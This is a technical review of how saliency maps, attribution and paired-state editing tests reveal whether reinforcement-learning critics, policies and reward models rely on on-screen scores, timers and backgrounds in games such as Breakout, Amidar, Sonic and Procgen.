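The mask M(i, j) is strongest at pixel (i, j) and fades over a distance of several pixels, so only the area around that pixel becomes blurred. The symbol ⊙ means that the images and the mask are multiplied pixel by pixel. The value saliency of the patch is

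$$S_V(t, i, j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\right)^2$$

where I<sub>1:t</sub> is the sequence of frames so far and I′<sub>1:t</sub> is the same sequence with the patch blurred in the latest frame. Greydanus and colleagues repeated the calculation for every fifth pixel in each direction to build up a map.

Suppose blurring the score lowers the estimate from 10 to 8. The saliency is then 2. It would also be 2 if the estimate rose to 12, so the map doesn't show whether the score was raising or lowering the estimate. A change of 4 gives a saliency of 8, so squaring exaggerates the difference between regions with large and small effects.

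The formula changes only the current frame, and Greydanus and colleagues' agents had memory. A critic that has stored the score from earlier frames could therefore show little saliency on the score display while still depending on it.

### The hint-pixel test

Greydanus and colleagues planted a shortcut to test whether their maps could expose it. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame and used the pixels' brightness to encode the action that a strong expert agent was most likely to choose. They then trained agents to predict the expert's policy from these frames, and gave a control group the same training with random values in the hint pixels.

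After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games. In a survey of 31 students who watched videos of Breakout, 48.4% thought the agent with useful hints had the more robust strategy and 35.5% chose the control agent. When they saw the same videos with saliency maps, 25.8% chose the agent with hints and 58.1% chose the control agent.

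The test shows that the maps can reveal a strong cue when the experimenter already knows where it is. It provides little evidence about critics, because the agents learned to imitate actions rather than predict returns. An equivalent test for a critic would add pixels to recorded games, with their brightness encoding the return that followed each frame.

### Disagreements between saliency methods

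Saliency can still be useful for debugging a value function. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a variant of DQN that calculates action values from a state-value stream and an advantage stream. An early version scored over 3,000 points, about as well as a comparable network, so its score did not reveal a problem. But the saliency map for the value stream was strong and chaotic, and only the advantage stream had learned anything sensible. The researchers then found two programming errors in the value stream.

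They used guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, because plain gradients were too noisy to be of much use. Adebayo and colleagues had criticized the method because its maps stayed similar when they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, which suggests that it mostly traces the edges of objects. Rosynski and colleagues dispute this criticism for reinforcement learning. Their debugging does show that the maps can depend on what a network has learned, but a score display has many sharp edges and could stand out for that reason alone. An experimenter can test for this by randomizing the critic's weights and drawing the map again. If the score is still highlighted, the map is no evidence that the trained critic uses it.

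Different methods can also disagree about the same agent. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency of the pixels in each object to measure how an agent's attention was divided between, for example, the ball, the paddles and the displayed scores. Their main method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output back one layer at a time and divides each unit's share among the units that fed it, so that the total stays the same. They repeated the analysis with plain gradients, with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and with blurring.

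In Beylier and colleagues' custom version of Pong, the three alternative methods all attributed more attention to the agent's own score than LRP did. They suggest that imprecise maps may explain the difference. The alternative methods put more than 60% of their saliency on the background, and when the paddle is near the top of the screen, some of its saliency may spill over onto the score next to it. If so, the apparent attention to the score is an artefact. But LRP could also have missed some real attention, and the maps alone can't show which explanation is right. All four methods also calculated saliency for a layer that the actor and critic share, so none of them measured the value estimate on its own.

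### Attribution from hidden features

A map of pixels doesn't show which features the network detected in them. The CoinRun study therefore traced the agent's value estimate to a hidden layer, the third of five convolutional layers, where the researchers could recognize features such as coins and buzzsaws.

They used a method called integrated gradients. Let a be the activations of the hidden layer for a given image, and let F be the part of the network that turns them into a value estimate. The attribution is

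$$\left[\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha\right] \odot a$$

The method scales the activations up from zero to their actual level, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies this average by the activations to get each unit's attribution. The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate when all the layer's activations are zero.

Averaging the gradient along the path matters when a feature has reached its full effect. Suppose the value estimate rises from 0 to 5 as a coin detector's activation goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 5. At an activation of 2, the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would miss the coin. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 5 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is 2.5, and multiplying by the activation of 2 gives the correct attribution of 5.

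To keep the results readable, the CoinRun researchers grouped the layer's 32 channels into a few combinations that tended to matter together. They identified what each combination detected from the image patches that activated it most. Positive attributions marked features that raised the estimate, such as a coin, and negative ones marked features that lowered it, such as a buzzsaw.

They then tested these labels by editing the weights of the next layer. When it ignored the buzzsaw feature, the agent's failures due to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of 10,000 levels, while other failures hardly changed. Removing the feature for enemies moving left raised failures due to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent hit them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited network must have had some other way to detect them. These experiments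 measured the agent's failures, but the same edit could test a critic by recording how much its estimate changes when it can no longer use a feature.

Attribution can be misleading when two cues always appear together. The end of a CoinRun level, for example, has both a coin and a long wall. If the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimate is the same either way, but the wall's attribution has the opposite sign. The CoinRun researchers suspect that this explains some of the odd signs in their results, such as buzzsaws that appeared to raise the estimate. Likewise, a positive attribution for a displayed score may partly offset a negative one for a cue that always changes with it.

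The method also depends on features that a person can recognize. When the researchers trained an agent on only 100 levels, its features became much harder to interpret. Attribution may therefore work worst on the agents most likely to have memorized their levels.

### Few saliency claims had an experiment behind them

Atrey and colleagues surveyed how researchers used saliency maps to explain reinforcement-learning agents. They found 46 such claims in 11 papers. In all of them, researchers interpreted a highlighted region as something the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation for its behaviour. Only three of the 46 claims had further experimental support.

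In one of these cases, the researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside it. The agent made its usual moves and left the pellet. In another, they flipped an enemy formation in Space Invaders, and the agent still tried to shoot from the left and failed. In the third, from *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) generated images of the submarine game Seaquest to which an agent assigned high action values. Many of the images showed the submarine almost out of oxygen, even when the agent preferred an action other than surfacing for air. When they then let the agent play, it died mainly from suffocation.

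Atrey and colleagues tested some explanations of their own with Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games whose internal variables can be edited. One popular explanation was that Breakout agents learn to aim at gaps in the brick wall, since the gaps are often highlighted. If so, moving a gap sideways should move the highlight with it. Instead, the highlight weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right, so it seemed to depend more on the gap's location than on the gap itself.

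### Editing the score in Amidar

Amidar is a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues trained an actor-critic agent on it and noticed that the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The agent might have learned to associate a rising score with more reward. Since the game is deterministic, it might also have used the score to look up its next move.

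They altered the score in four ways and averaged the results of each over 50 samples of the first 1,000 steps of a game. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the object saliency of the score, both relative to the original game. Object saliency measures the effect of masking an object.

| Alteration | Displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
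| Intermittent reset | Set to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Random | Set to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed | Held at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 |
| Decreasing | Starts at 3,000 and drops by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 |

Every alteration changed the agent's total reward, usually because the agent died early, and the two that made the score jump around harmed its performance most. But the saliency of the score changed over time almost as it did in the original game. A saliency map would therefore look much the same whether an agent copes with a wrong score or soon dies because of it.

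Even the largest correlation, 0.274, means that changes in saliency account for only about 7.5% of the variation in the change in reward. Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of the correlations were statistically insignificant, but their table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values match a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent. Neighbouring steps in a game are closely related, so the correlations are less certain than they look. Some of the correlation may also arise because, after an agent died, they carried its last reward forward and set the saliency to zero.

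The experiment shows that the agent's behaviour depended on the score. It doesn't show whether the agent's value estimates did, because Atrey and colleagues measured reward and saliency but not the critic's output. Beylier and colleagues' test of Breakout has the same limitation. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above it had no measurable effect on any of their agents' performance, whereas changing the colour of the bricks made DQN fail almost completely. However, the recoloured score was still readable, and a policy could also ignore the score while the critic relied on it.

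### A paired-state test for value estimates

An experimenter can test a critic by editing the game in the same way and recording the value estimate as well as the reward. No published study appears to have done the whole test for a displayed score. Naderi and colleagues did the first half in Crafter by changing one feature of a state at a time and recording the critic's output.

The experimenter lets the agent play normally and saves a few hundred game states from different stages. Each saved state has to include everything that affects the future, such as hidden counters and the state of the random number generator. The experimenter then copies each state and changes only the cue, for example by raising the score from 40 to 90. The game program draws the screen from the altered copy. If the critic receives several recent frames at once, the altered score has to appear in all of them.

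The next step is to run the critic on both versions and record the difference:

$$\Delta V = V(o') - V(o)$$

Here o is the observation from the original state and o′ is the one from the altered state. The average absolute difference over all pairs is a better summary than the plain average, in which positive and negative differences would cancel out. Testing several values of the cue is also better than testing one, because it shows whether the estimate changes steadily with the score.

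The experimenter then measures how much the cue changes the true return. They run both games to the end many times, controlling the agent's actions either by replaying recorded moves or by showing the agent the score it would have seen without the alteration. The difference between the average returns is ΔG. These returns must use the same discount factor and version of the reward as the critic's training. For example, many Atari agents learn from rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so their estimates can't be meaningfully compared with the actual game score.

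Random events can hide a small effect. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20, the difference between two averages of 50 runs has a standard error of 4, and averaging 200 runs only reduces it to 2. Using the same random events in both versions of a pair removes most of this noise. If the cue has no effect on the game, the two returns are then exactly equal.

Comparing ΔV with ΔG shows whether the critic's response to the cue matches the cue's effect on the game. The agent's response to the cue can also change the return, so the experimenter needs a third measurement, in which the agent sees the altered cue and acts freely. The table gives four possible results, without discounting. The first two use the level with 100 coins, where the counter changes from 40 to 90. The others use the game that gives a reward of 1 per second, where the countdown changes from 30 seconds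 to 10.

| Case | Change in estimate | Change in return, actions controlled | Change in return, agent free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin counter, policy ignores it | −44 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin counter, agent leaves when it reads 90 | −44 | 0 | −60 |
| Countdown, critic uses it | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Countdown, critic ignores it | 0 | −20 | −20 |

In the first case, the critic relies on a spurious cue, which makes its estimate wrong by 44. In the second, it relies on the same cue, but the agent really does abandon 60 coins, so the estimate is right to fall, though it doesn't fall far enough. In the third case, the critic is correct to use the countdown, and in the fourth it misses something that matters. From the first two columns alone, the experimenter could not tell a false forecast from an accurate forecast of the agent's own mistake.

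### Images the agent has never seen

If the counter always matched the number of remaining coins in training, a counter that shows 90 when 60 coins remain is new to the critic. The experimenter has to make the two differ to find out which one the critic uses, so some unfamiliarity is unavoidable. But an unfamiliar image can also change the estimate for reasons unrelated to the number on the counter.

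A gray square over the score creates edges and colours that the game never draws, and a blur creates a smudge. Optimizing an image from scratch strays even further from real frames. Rupprecht and colleagues found that standard methods for generating an image with a high action value produced pictures that looked nothing like the game, so they trained a generative model on 10,000 frames to keep the results close to real ones. To check the model, they let agents play from its reconstructions of the screen. In Pong the agent scored 14 points with or without the reconstruction, but in Q\*bert its score fell from 64 to 31. A tester who uses a model to edit camera images could run the same check by passing the images through the model without changing the cue. If the value estimates change anyway, the model is part of the cause.

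Two further comparisons help to show whether the critic is responding to the cue or to the unfamiliarity of the altered image. The experimenter can make an equally large change to something irrelevant, such as the colour of the border. If the estimate changes just as much, the critic may be reacting to unfamiliar images in general. The experimenter can also try many values of the cue. An estimate that falls smoothly as the counter goes from 40 to 50 to 60 suggests that the critic uses the number, while one that changes erratically suggests that the unfamiliar images are disrupting it. The same reasoning could apply to Amidar, where the agent performed better with a steady but wrong score than with one that jumped. The jumps themselves may have disrupted its behaviour, so those results don't show that it used the score to measure progress.

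Sometimes the experimenter can test a cue without editing the game. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested Amidar agents from two kinds of unfamiliar starting points. Off-policy states are ones that the game allows but the agent's own play wouldn't normally produce, such as those reached by a human or another agent. Unreachable states can be produced only by editing the game. For the coin counter, an off-policy test could let a careless player skip half the coins, so that the counter shows a low number near the exit. The experimenter can then compare the critic's estimate with the agent's actual returns from there, but this doesn't isolate the counter as cleanly as a pair of states does, because other things also differ.

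### Edits that change more than intended

Even a small edit can be fat-handed, meaning that it changes more than the cue. Atari environments usually calculate the reward as the change in the stored score. If the experimenter changes the score from 40 to 90 and lets the game continue, the agent may receive a false reward of 50 on the next step. The return then seems to depend on the score, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the cue is real. To avoid this, the experimenter has to reset the reward calculation as well or leave out that step.

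A timer can have similar side effects, since a game may also use it to decide when enemies appear or how fast they move. Changing it then tests several things at once. One safeguard is to compare the two versions of a state before running them. Their images should differ only where the cue is drawn, and the game's variables only in the cue. Both conditions should still hold after one step with the same action and the same random events. If an enemy has moved differently, either the cue affects the game or the edit changed something else.

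Painting a new number over the old one on the screen avoids these side effects, and it may be the only option if nobody can edit the environment, as with a real robot. Atrey and colleagues note that pixel edits can replace some of their game edits but take more work. A pixel edit can measure ΔV but not ΔG, so the experimenter has to know from the rules whether the cue matters.

Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well for repeated edits when the agent has memory, because it may remember earlier versions. If the score changes from 40 to 90 in a single frame, the critic may respond to the jump itself, or its memory of the earlier score may hide the effect. For a paired-state test, the experimenter can instead replay the whole episode to the critic twice, starting from an empty memory each time, once with the original score and once with the score 50 points higher throughout.

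## Scores and timers displayed on the screen

The score and the clock appear in the same place in every frame of a game, and both usually change as the game progresses. A network can therefore use them to predict reward. Researchers have found signs of this in critics, policies and reward models, mostly through saliency maps. Most of the evidence shows that a display affects an output, but not whether the effect is correct.

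### Why a display predicts the return

A higher score can be a sign of either a higher or a lower return. In the level with 100 coins, a higher count means that less reward remains. In a game that gets harder, a higher score can mean that the agent will not survive much longer. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per second and has a 1% chance of dying each second until it reaches 50 points, when the game speeds up and the chance rises to 5%. Without discounting, its expected return is about 52 points at the start of the game and about 20 points once the score shows 50.

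The points an agent can expect also depend on how many lives it has left. An agent that averages 2,000 points per life can expect 6,000 points with three lives left and 2,000 with one. Many games show the remaining lives as icons, which are part of the state. The score is a rougher indicator of how many lives are left, because an agent with 5,000 points has probably lost a life or two. Some training programs end the episode whenever the agent loses a life. Points from later lives then don't count toward the value, so the icons and the score aren't needed to estimate them.

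A high score can also predict a higher return when levels vary in difficulty, because an agent with many points after a minute is probably in an easy level and can expect to score more. A critic trained on both easy and hard levels may learn to raise its estimate as the score rises, the opposite of what a critic learns on the coin level.

A timer predicts the return because it shows how long the agent has been playing. From this, the critic can infer roughly how far the agent has got and, if there is a time limit, how many steps remain.

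The same information often appears elsewhere on the screen in a less convenient form. In Ms. Pac-Man, a critic could estimate how much of the maze is left by counting the remaining dots, which are scattered over most of the image. The score gives nearly the same information in a few digits at a fixed position. This makes it an available feature in the sense used in the shortcut studies, although no experiment has measured how much easier it is for a critic to use than the dots.

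With a discount of 0.99, the score is useful mainly for predicting rewards over the next few hundred steps. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a high score could mean that the remaining dots are far apart, so rewards will come more slowly.

### Enduro and the dueling network

An early sign that value estimates depend on a score display came from a network that calculates them separately. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divided a Q-learning network into a value stream, which gives one number for the state, and an advantage stream, which gives one number for each action. The network adds them together as follows:

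$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \left(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\right)$$

Here |𝒜| is the number of actions. The term in brackets averages to zero over the actions, so V(s) is the average of the action values. This differs slightly from the value function defined at the start, which weights the actions by how often the policy chooses them. If three actions have values of 10, 10 and 4, the value stream gives 8, while an agent that always picks the best action can expect 10.

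Wang and colleagues computed gradient saliency maps for the value and advantage streams in Enduro, a racing game. At one moment, when the road ahead was clear, the value stream was sensitive to the score and to the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream was not very sensitive to anything, because steering hardly mattered. At another moment, with a car directly in front, the advantage stream was sensitive to that car.

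The value stream adds the same amount to the estimated value of every action. So if the score affects only this stream, a false score would make the value estimate wrong but could change the agent's driving only through further training.

The score display in Enduro is also a poor example of a spurious cue. The panel at the bottom of the screen shows the distance driven, the day, and how many cars the player still has to pass. A player must pass 200 cars on the first day and 300 on each later day, or the race ends. Suppose a driver will pass 40 more cars that day. The race continues if the panel shows 30 cars to go and ends if it shows 90. Changing the game's stored count therefore changes the return even when the driver's actions stay the same, so the count is part of the state.

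The correct response to the count depends on the time of day. With a discount of 0.99, the race ending should hardly affect the value estimate until the last few hundred steps of the day. A value stream that reacts strongly to the count in the morning may be relying on something else that the count predicts, such as how heavy the traffic will be. Wang and colleagues' maps can't separate these possibilities. They also show the score as one region, so they don't distinguish the count from the distance, which does not affect the quota.

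### Breakout's second wall

Zahavy and colleagues suggested that a DQN agent's reliance on the score might stop it from doing well later in a game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a second wall appears after the player clears the first. By their count, each wall is worth 448 points, for a maximum of 896, but the best agents at the time scored around 450. Only the score distinguishes the second wall from the first, so they suspected that the agents were overfitting to the score.

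This could happen with a simple critic. During the first wall, the points left in the bricks always equal 448 minus the score, so training on that wall alone cannot determine whether the critic uses the bricks or the score. If it weights them equally, as in the earlier example with a progress measure and a display, then at the start of the second wall it averages 448 points from the bricks with 0 from the score and estimates 224, half of what the wall is worth.

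Zahavy and colleagues supported their suspicion with gradient maps of DQN's value estimates in several games, which highlighted the score pixels. The maps are evidence about the value estimates, but they don't show that the score caused the poor results on the second wall. Zahavy and colleagues' analysis of Breakout suggests another cause. When only a few bricks remained, the agent returned to the same situations many times because the ball had settled into a fixed path that missed them. An agent that often gets stuck like this has little experience of the second wall and would probably play badly there even without a score on the screen.

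They proposed training an agent without the score pixels to find out more. A later experiment, described below, did this and produced lower returns in Breakout. Its agents averaged fewer than 448 points, so it provides little evidence about the second wall.

In the same study, DQN's value estimates for Seaquest were highly correlated with the submarine's remaining oxygen, which a bar on the screen shows. A critic should use this bar, because the same moves can end in suffocation if the submarine starts with less oxygen.

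The critic also failed to account for whether the player had collected a diver. A submarine that surfaces with a diver refills its oxygen, but one that surfaces without any loses a life. A few pixels show whether the player has a diver, and the agent's internal representation distinguished the two cases. However, neither having a diver nor being close to refuelling raised the value estimate. An observer who saw that the critic tracked the oxygen bar might wrongly conclude that it had learned the whole refuelling task.

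### Pac-Man agents with and without attention

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) compared the value estimates and policies of two actor-critic agents in a Pac-Man game. The baseline agent was a standard network without memory. The other had an attention mechanism that let it take in information from only a few parts of the screen at each step, chosen based on what it had stored in memory.

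The researchers let each agent play for more than 200 frames, then followed Greydanus and colleagues in blurring one part of the final frame at a time. The baseline agent's policy and value estimate came from the same residual network, but the policy depended mostly on the area around Pac-Man and the value estimate mostly on the score. The attention agent's value estimate depended instead on the paths that Pac-Man might take through the maze.

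The agents differed in more than attention, so the comparison does not establish that attention made the critic rely on the game itself. The attention agent also had memory and received its previous reward as an input at every step, so it could have kept a running total of reward without reading the score. It could also have remembered the score from earlier frames, which the blur did not affect.

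Mott and colleagues report that their attention agents commonly looked at the score, along with the player, enemies and useful items. They call the score an important factor in calculating the value function. In Enduro, for example, one attention head (a part of the mechanism that selects its own areas of the screen) mostly followed the player's car and the score. But they did not change the score, so their attention maps can't show how wrong the value estimates would be if the score were false.

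### Sonic with nothing but a scoreboard

The strongest experiment on a displayed score and timer tested policies rather than value functions. Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, where the reward corresponds to how far right the character moves. They stopped training when the policy reached a reward of 5,000 and tested it on 11 unseen levels, averaging the reward over several starting positions. Saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top left corner, along with parts of the background.

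An agent trained to play Sonic with only the scoreboard visible still reached a reward of 5,000. It could not see Sonic, the ground or any enemy, but because the game is deterministic, it could use the numbers to memorize when to jump.

A clock alone would not distinguish the 47 levels, since it starts at zero in all of them. The scoreboard in Sonic also shows points and collected rings, which soon differ between levels and could help the agent recognize where it is. An agent can also make some progress in most levels by running right and jumping often. Song and colleagues do not separate these explanations, but any of them would leave the agent poorly prepared for a new level.

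They also trained agents on the normal image with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. The table shows the average reward on the unseen levels for two networks: NatureCNN, the small convolutional network used in DQN, and IMPALA, a deeper network with residual connections.

| Network | Test reward, scoreboard visible | Test reward, scoreboard covered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 89 (8.5%) |
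| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 120 (10.6%) |

The standard deviation between training runs was 40. With three runs per condition, for example, the standard error of each difference would be about 33, so both improvements would be larger than chance alone would usually produce. The improvement in both networks is further evidence that the effect isn't due to chance.

But covering the scoreboard solved only a small part of the problem. The agents earned 5,000 in training but only 1,141 or 1,250 on new levels. The test used different starting positions, so the training and test scores are not strictly comparable, but the agents had clearly learned much else that did not carry over. Agents did well in training whether they saw only the scoreboard or had it covered, but neither result shows how much a normal agent relied on it.

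Song and colleagues did not measure the value estimates, but a critic would have good reason to use the timer. Suppose a trained agent earns a reward of 50 per second for 100 seconds. Without discounting, the correct estimate at 40 seconds is 3,000 for the remaining 60 seconds, and a critic that uses only the timer can learn this. If the agent gets stuck against a wall after 10 seconds in a new level, the critic still predicts 3,000 at 40 seconds, although the agent will earn nothing more. The estimate would keep falling by 50 per second, as if the agent were still making progress.

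The timer has some effect on the game, since the player loses a life when it reaches ten minutes. Like the score, which earns an extra life at 10,000 points, the timer is part of the state in one range and nearly spurious in another. In a level that takes a minute or two, most of the reliance on the timer would be spurious.

### Reward models that read the score

A reward model predicts the reward for the current step and is used when nobody can write down a reward function. For example, people can compare recordings of an agent's behaviour, and the model learns what they prefer. A critic can then learn to predict the sum of the model's outputs. If the model depends on a displayed score or timer, the critic's training targets will too.

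*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a model that learns from a human driver. The brake light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the model might learn to reward braking when the light is on, although the light isn't the reason for braking.

In Michaud and colleagues' Atari experiments, a convolutional network received the four latest frames and learned to predict the game's true reward, which was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. It was trained on games played by an expert agent. The researchers expected training on the true reward to give more accurate models than training on noisy human judgements. They then blurred parts of the image to find out what the predictions depended on.

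In Seaquest, the model depended most consistently on the score display, because the displayed score changes in the same frame for which the model has to predict the reward. The model can compare that frame with the previous ones and predict a reward whenever the digits change, without being able to read them. Breakout also displays a score, but it changes one step after the reward, which is too late to help. There the model depended on the ball, because it has to work out from the ball's position and direction whether the ball is about to hit a brick.

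This delay would not prevent a value function from using the score. A reward model needs to detect a change at exactly the right moment, but a critic predicts rewards over hundreds of steps, so a score that is one step out of date makes almost no difference to its forecast. Breakout's score could therefore be useful to DQN's value estimates even though it was useless to the reward model. For the same reason, a finding about which cues a reward model uses doesn't apply to a critic trained on the same game.

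Michaud and colleagues next removed the score from the screen without retraining the reward models. The Breakout model's predictions did not change, but the Seaquest model's became much noisier. The researchers also trained PPO agents for 10 million steps, with and without the score on the screen. Some agents learned from the game's true reward and others from the reward model, which had always been trained with the score visible. The table below gives the agents' returns according to the true reward. Its last column is calculated from the other two.

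| Game | Score on screen | Return after training on the true reward | Return after training on the learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | yes | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | no | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | yes | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | no | 934 | 540 | 58% |

In Seaquest, removing the score lowered the return of agents trained on the learned reward by 24%, which seems surprisingly little given that the reward model had lost its main cue. Michaud and colleagues conclude that a reward model can still train a fairly good policy after its outputs have changed a great deal. But the return of agents trained on the true reward fell by 47%, although their reward had not changed. Removing the score must have deprived these agents of something else, presumably information that the policy or the critic had used.

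The Breakout results suggest the same. The reward model's predictions stayed the same without the score, yet the agents trained on them did 37% worse. Removing the score changed the input to both the agent and the reward model, so the table cannot show how much each change contributed. Showing the score to only one of them at a time would have separated the two effects. The table also gives one number per condition with no measure of variation between runs, and returns in Atari games can vary widely.

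These returns are measures of policies, and a reward model can also affect value estimates in ways that they don't reveal. Michaud and colleagues mention a known result about adding a shaping term to the reward. If Φ is any function of the state, replacing the reward R with

$$R + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

leaves the best policy unchanged. It does change the value function. When the shaped rewards are added up from time t, each Φ cancels with the one in the next step, and only the first remains, so the return becomes

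$$G_t - \Phi(S_t)$$

provided that Φ is 0 at the end of the episode. Suppose a reward model has learned a shaping term equal to a hundredth of the displayed score. An agent trained on it could play perfectly, but a critic that accurately predicted the model's rewards would give an estimate 30 too low when the display showed 3,000. Good play is therefore no evidence that a critic trained on a learned reward gives accurate forecasts of the true one.

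### Hiding the display

Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score from Atari games when testing methods for learning rewards. Otherwise a model can succeed by relying on a display that real tasks don't have. The recommendation also applies to learning from human preferences, because the people who compare the recordings can see the score too, and the model may learn to copy their choices.

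The obvious way to hide a display is to paint a black rectangle over it, as Song and colleagues did in Sonic. The rectangle has to be there from the start of training, because adding it later both removes a cue the network has learned to use and makes the image unfamiliar. The missing cue alone can change a network's output, as happened with the Seaquest reward model.

The rectangle can still leave other sources of the same information in place. Mott and colleagues' attention agent received its last reward as an input, so it could have counted its points with the whole display covered. Scenery or the number of remaining bricks can also show progress. A critic that loses the score may therefore come to rely more on another cue, which helps only if that cue is part of the state.

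A designer could also leave the display visible but make it less informative, for example by adding a random number to the displayed score at the start of each training episode. The total would no longer indicate progress, so a critic would gain little from it. This would not fix the Seaquest reward model, because the digits would still change at every reward. Removing that cue would require freezing the display, hiding it or changing it at random times. No published experiment appears to have compared how these options affect value estimates.

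### Object-based masks

To paint over a score, someone has to know where it is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) tried a more general method, OCCAM. It finds the objects on the screen, draws a box around each one, and blacks out everything outside the boxes. The agent then learns from what is left.

Whether object-based masking removes the score depends on whether the program counts the score as an object. *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter paper on the same idea by Blüml and colleagues, keeps the boxes of all "game-relevant" objects, but it is unclear whether these include the score. *OCAtari*, by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, describes the software that supplies the objects. This software has a setting named "hud", short for heads-up display, which means the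 scores and gauges shown on top of a game. The example in its instructions switches this setting on. Object-based masking therefore does not guarantee that the score is gone, and anyone using it for that purpose would have to check the masked images.

The type of mask also affects whether the agent can read a displayed score. OCCAM's object masks keep the original pixels inside each box, so a boxed score would remain readable. Its binary masks fill every box with the same value, so a boxed score would become a solid rectangle, and the agent could learn from it only if the box changed size, for example when the score gained a digit. An oxygen bar would also become a solid rectangle, but its width might still show how much oxygen is left if the box shrinks with the bar.

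Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents on Atari games and measured their scores, so their results are about policies. Object masks often helped. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents with normal images scored 3,174, those with object masks scored 5,880, and those that received a separate binary image for each type of object scored 7,188. In Pong, agents with normal images won 21 to 0, but lost on average when the opponent stood still while the ball moved away from it. Agents with object masks won this altered game by an average of 20 points. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the score display, because the masks also removed the background.

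### When hiding removes needed information

Song and colleagues found that agents did better without the scoreboard, while Michaud and colleagues found that agents did worse without the score. Song's Sonic agents had to play new levels, where memorized timings were useless. Michaud's Atari agents played the same game in training and testing, so a cue that predicted the return in training still predicted it in testing. Hiding a display, even a spurious one, may therefore worsen results when the game stays the same.

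Blacking out a display does more harm when the display contains part of the state. Without the car count, an Enduro critic can't detect when the driver is about to miss the quota, and without the oxygen bar, a Seaquest critic can't detect when the submarine is about to run out of air. Blacking out all displays would remove both, so the designer has to decide about each one separately.

Breakout's score is harder to classify. It may have no effect on the ball or the bricks, but it shows whether the player is facing the first wall or the second. This matters because no third wall follows. Suppose an agent can expect 350 more points at the start of the first wall and 200 at the start of the second, and that it reaches the second in a quarter of its games. Without the score, the two situations look identical to a critic without memory. For every 100 games it sees the full wall 125 times, and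 its best estimate is

$$\frac{100 \times 350 + 25 \times 200}{125} = 320$$

The estimate is 30 points too low at the first wall and 120 too high at the second. Hiding the score would let the policy treat both walls the same way, as Zahavy and colleagues hoped, but it would make the critic's forecast worse. Giving the critic the wall number instead of the score would avoid this conflict.

A designer can also give the policy and the critic different inputs. The critic isn't used to choose actions after training, so it could keep the display while the policy learns without it. The policy then can't come to depend on the display directly, and the critic has more information for estimating advantages. This only works if the two use separate layers to process the image. In Mott and colleagues' baseline, they shared those layers. The critic can also still depend on the display, which is a problem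 if somebody later uses its estimates as forecasts in a game whose display has changed.

In Riverraid, the player flies a jet along a river and has to stay between its banks. OCCAM's masks hid the river, which is part of the state, yet in training the agents with masks scored between 7,939 and 8,160, slightly more than the 7,849 of agents with normal images. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned the river's course by playing. When they replaced it with a straight river of constant width, the agents with normal images still scored 6,689, but those with masks fell to between 2,705 and 2,932. The masks removed many misleading details, but they also made the agents rely on a memorized course, which no longer worked when the river changed.

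## Backgrounds that reveal how many steps remain

A level's background can reveal how many steps remain if every level looks different and the agent takes about the same number of steps to get through it each time. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) described this problem in Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, including CoinRun. An agent usually trains on 200 fixed levels and is then tested on new ones.

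### Two Ninja levels with the same opening

In the Procgen game Ninja, the goal is always somewhere to the right. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching it and nothing otherwise. Raileanu and Fergus compare two levels that start with the agent, bombs and platform in equivalent positions, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. Moving right is the best action in both. A PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. The screen shows only part of a level, so the only clues to its length in the opening view are colours and patterns that have no inherent connection to it.

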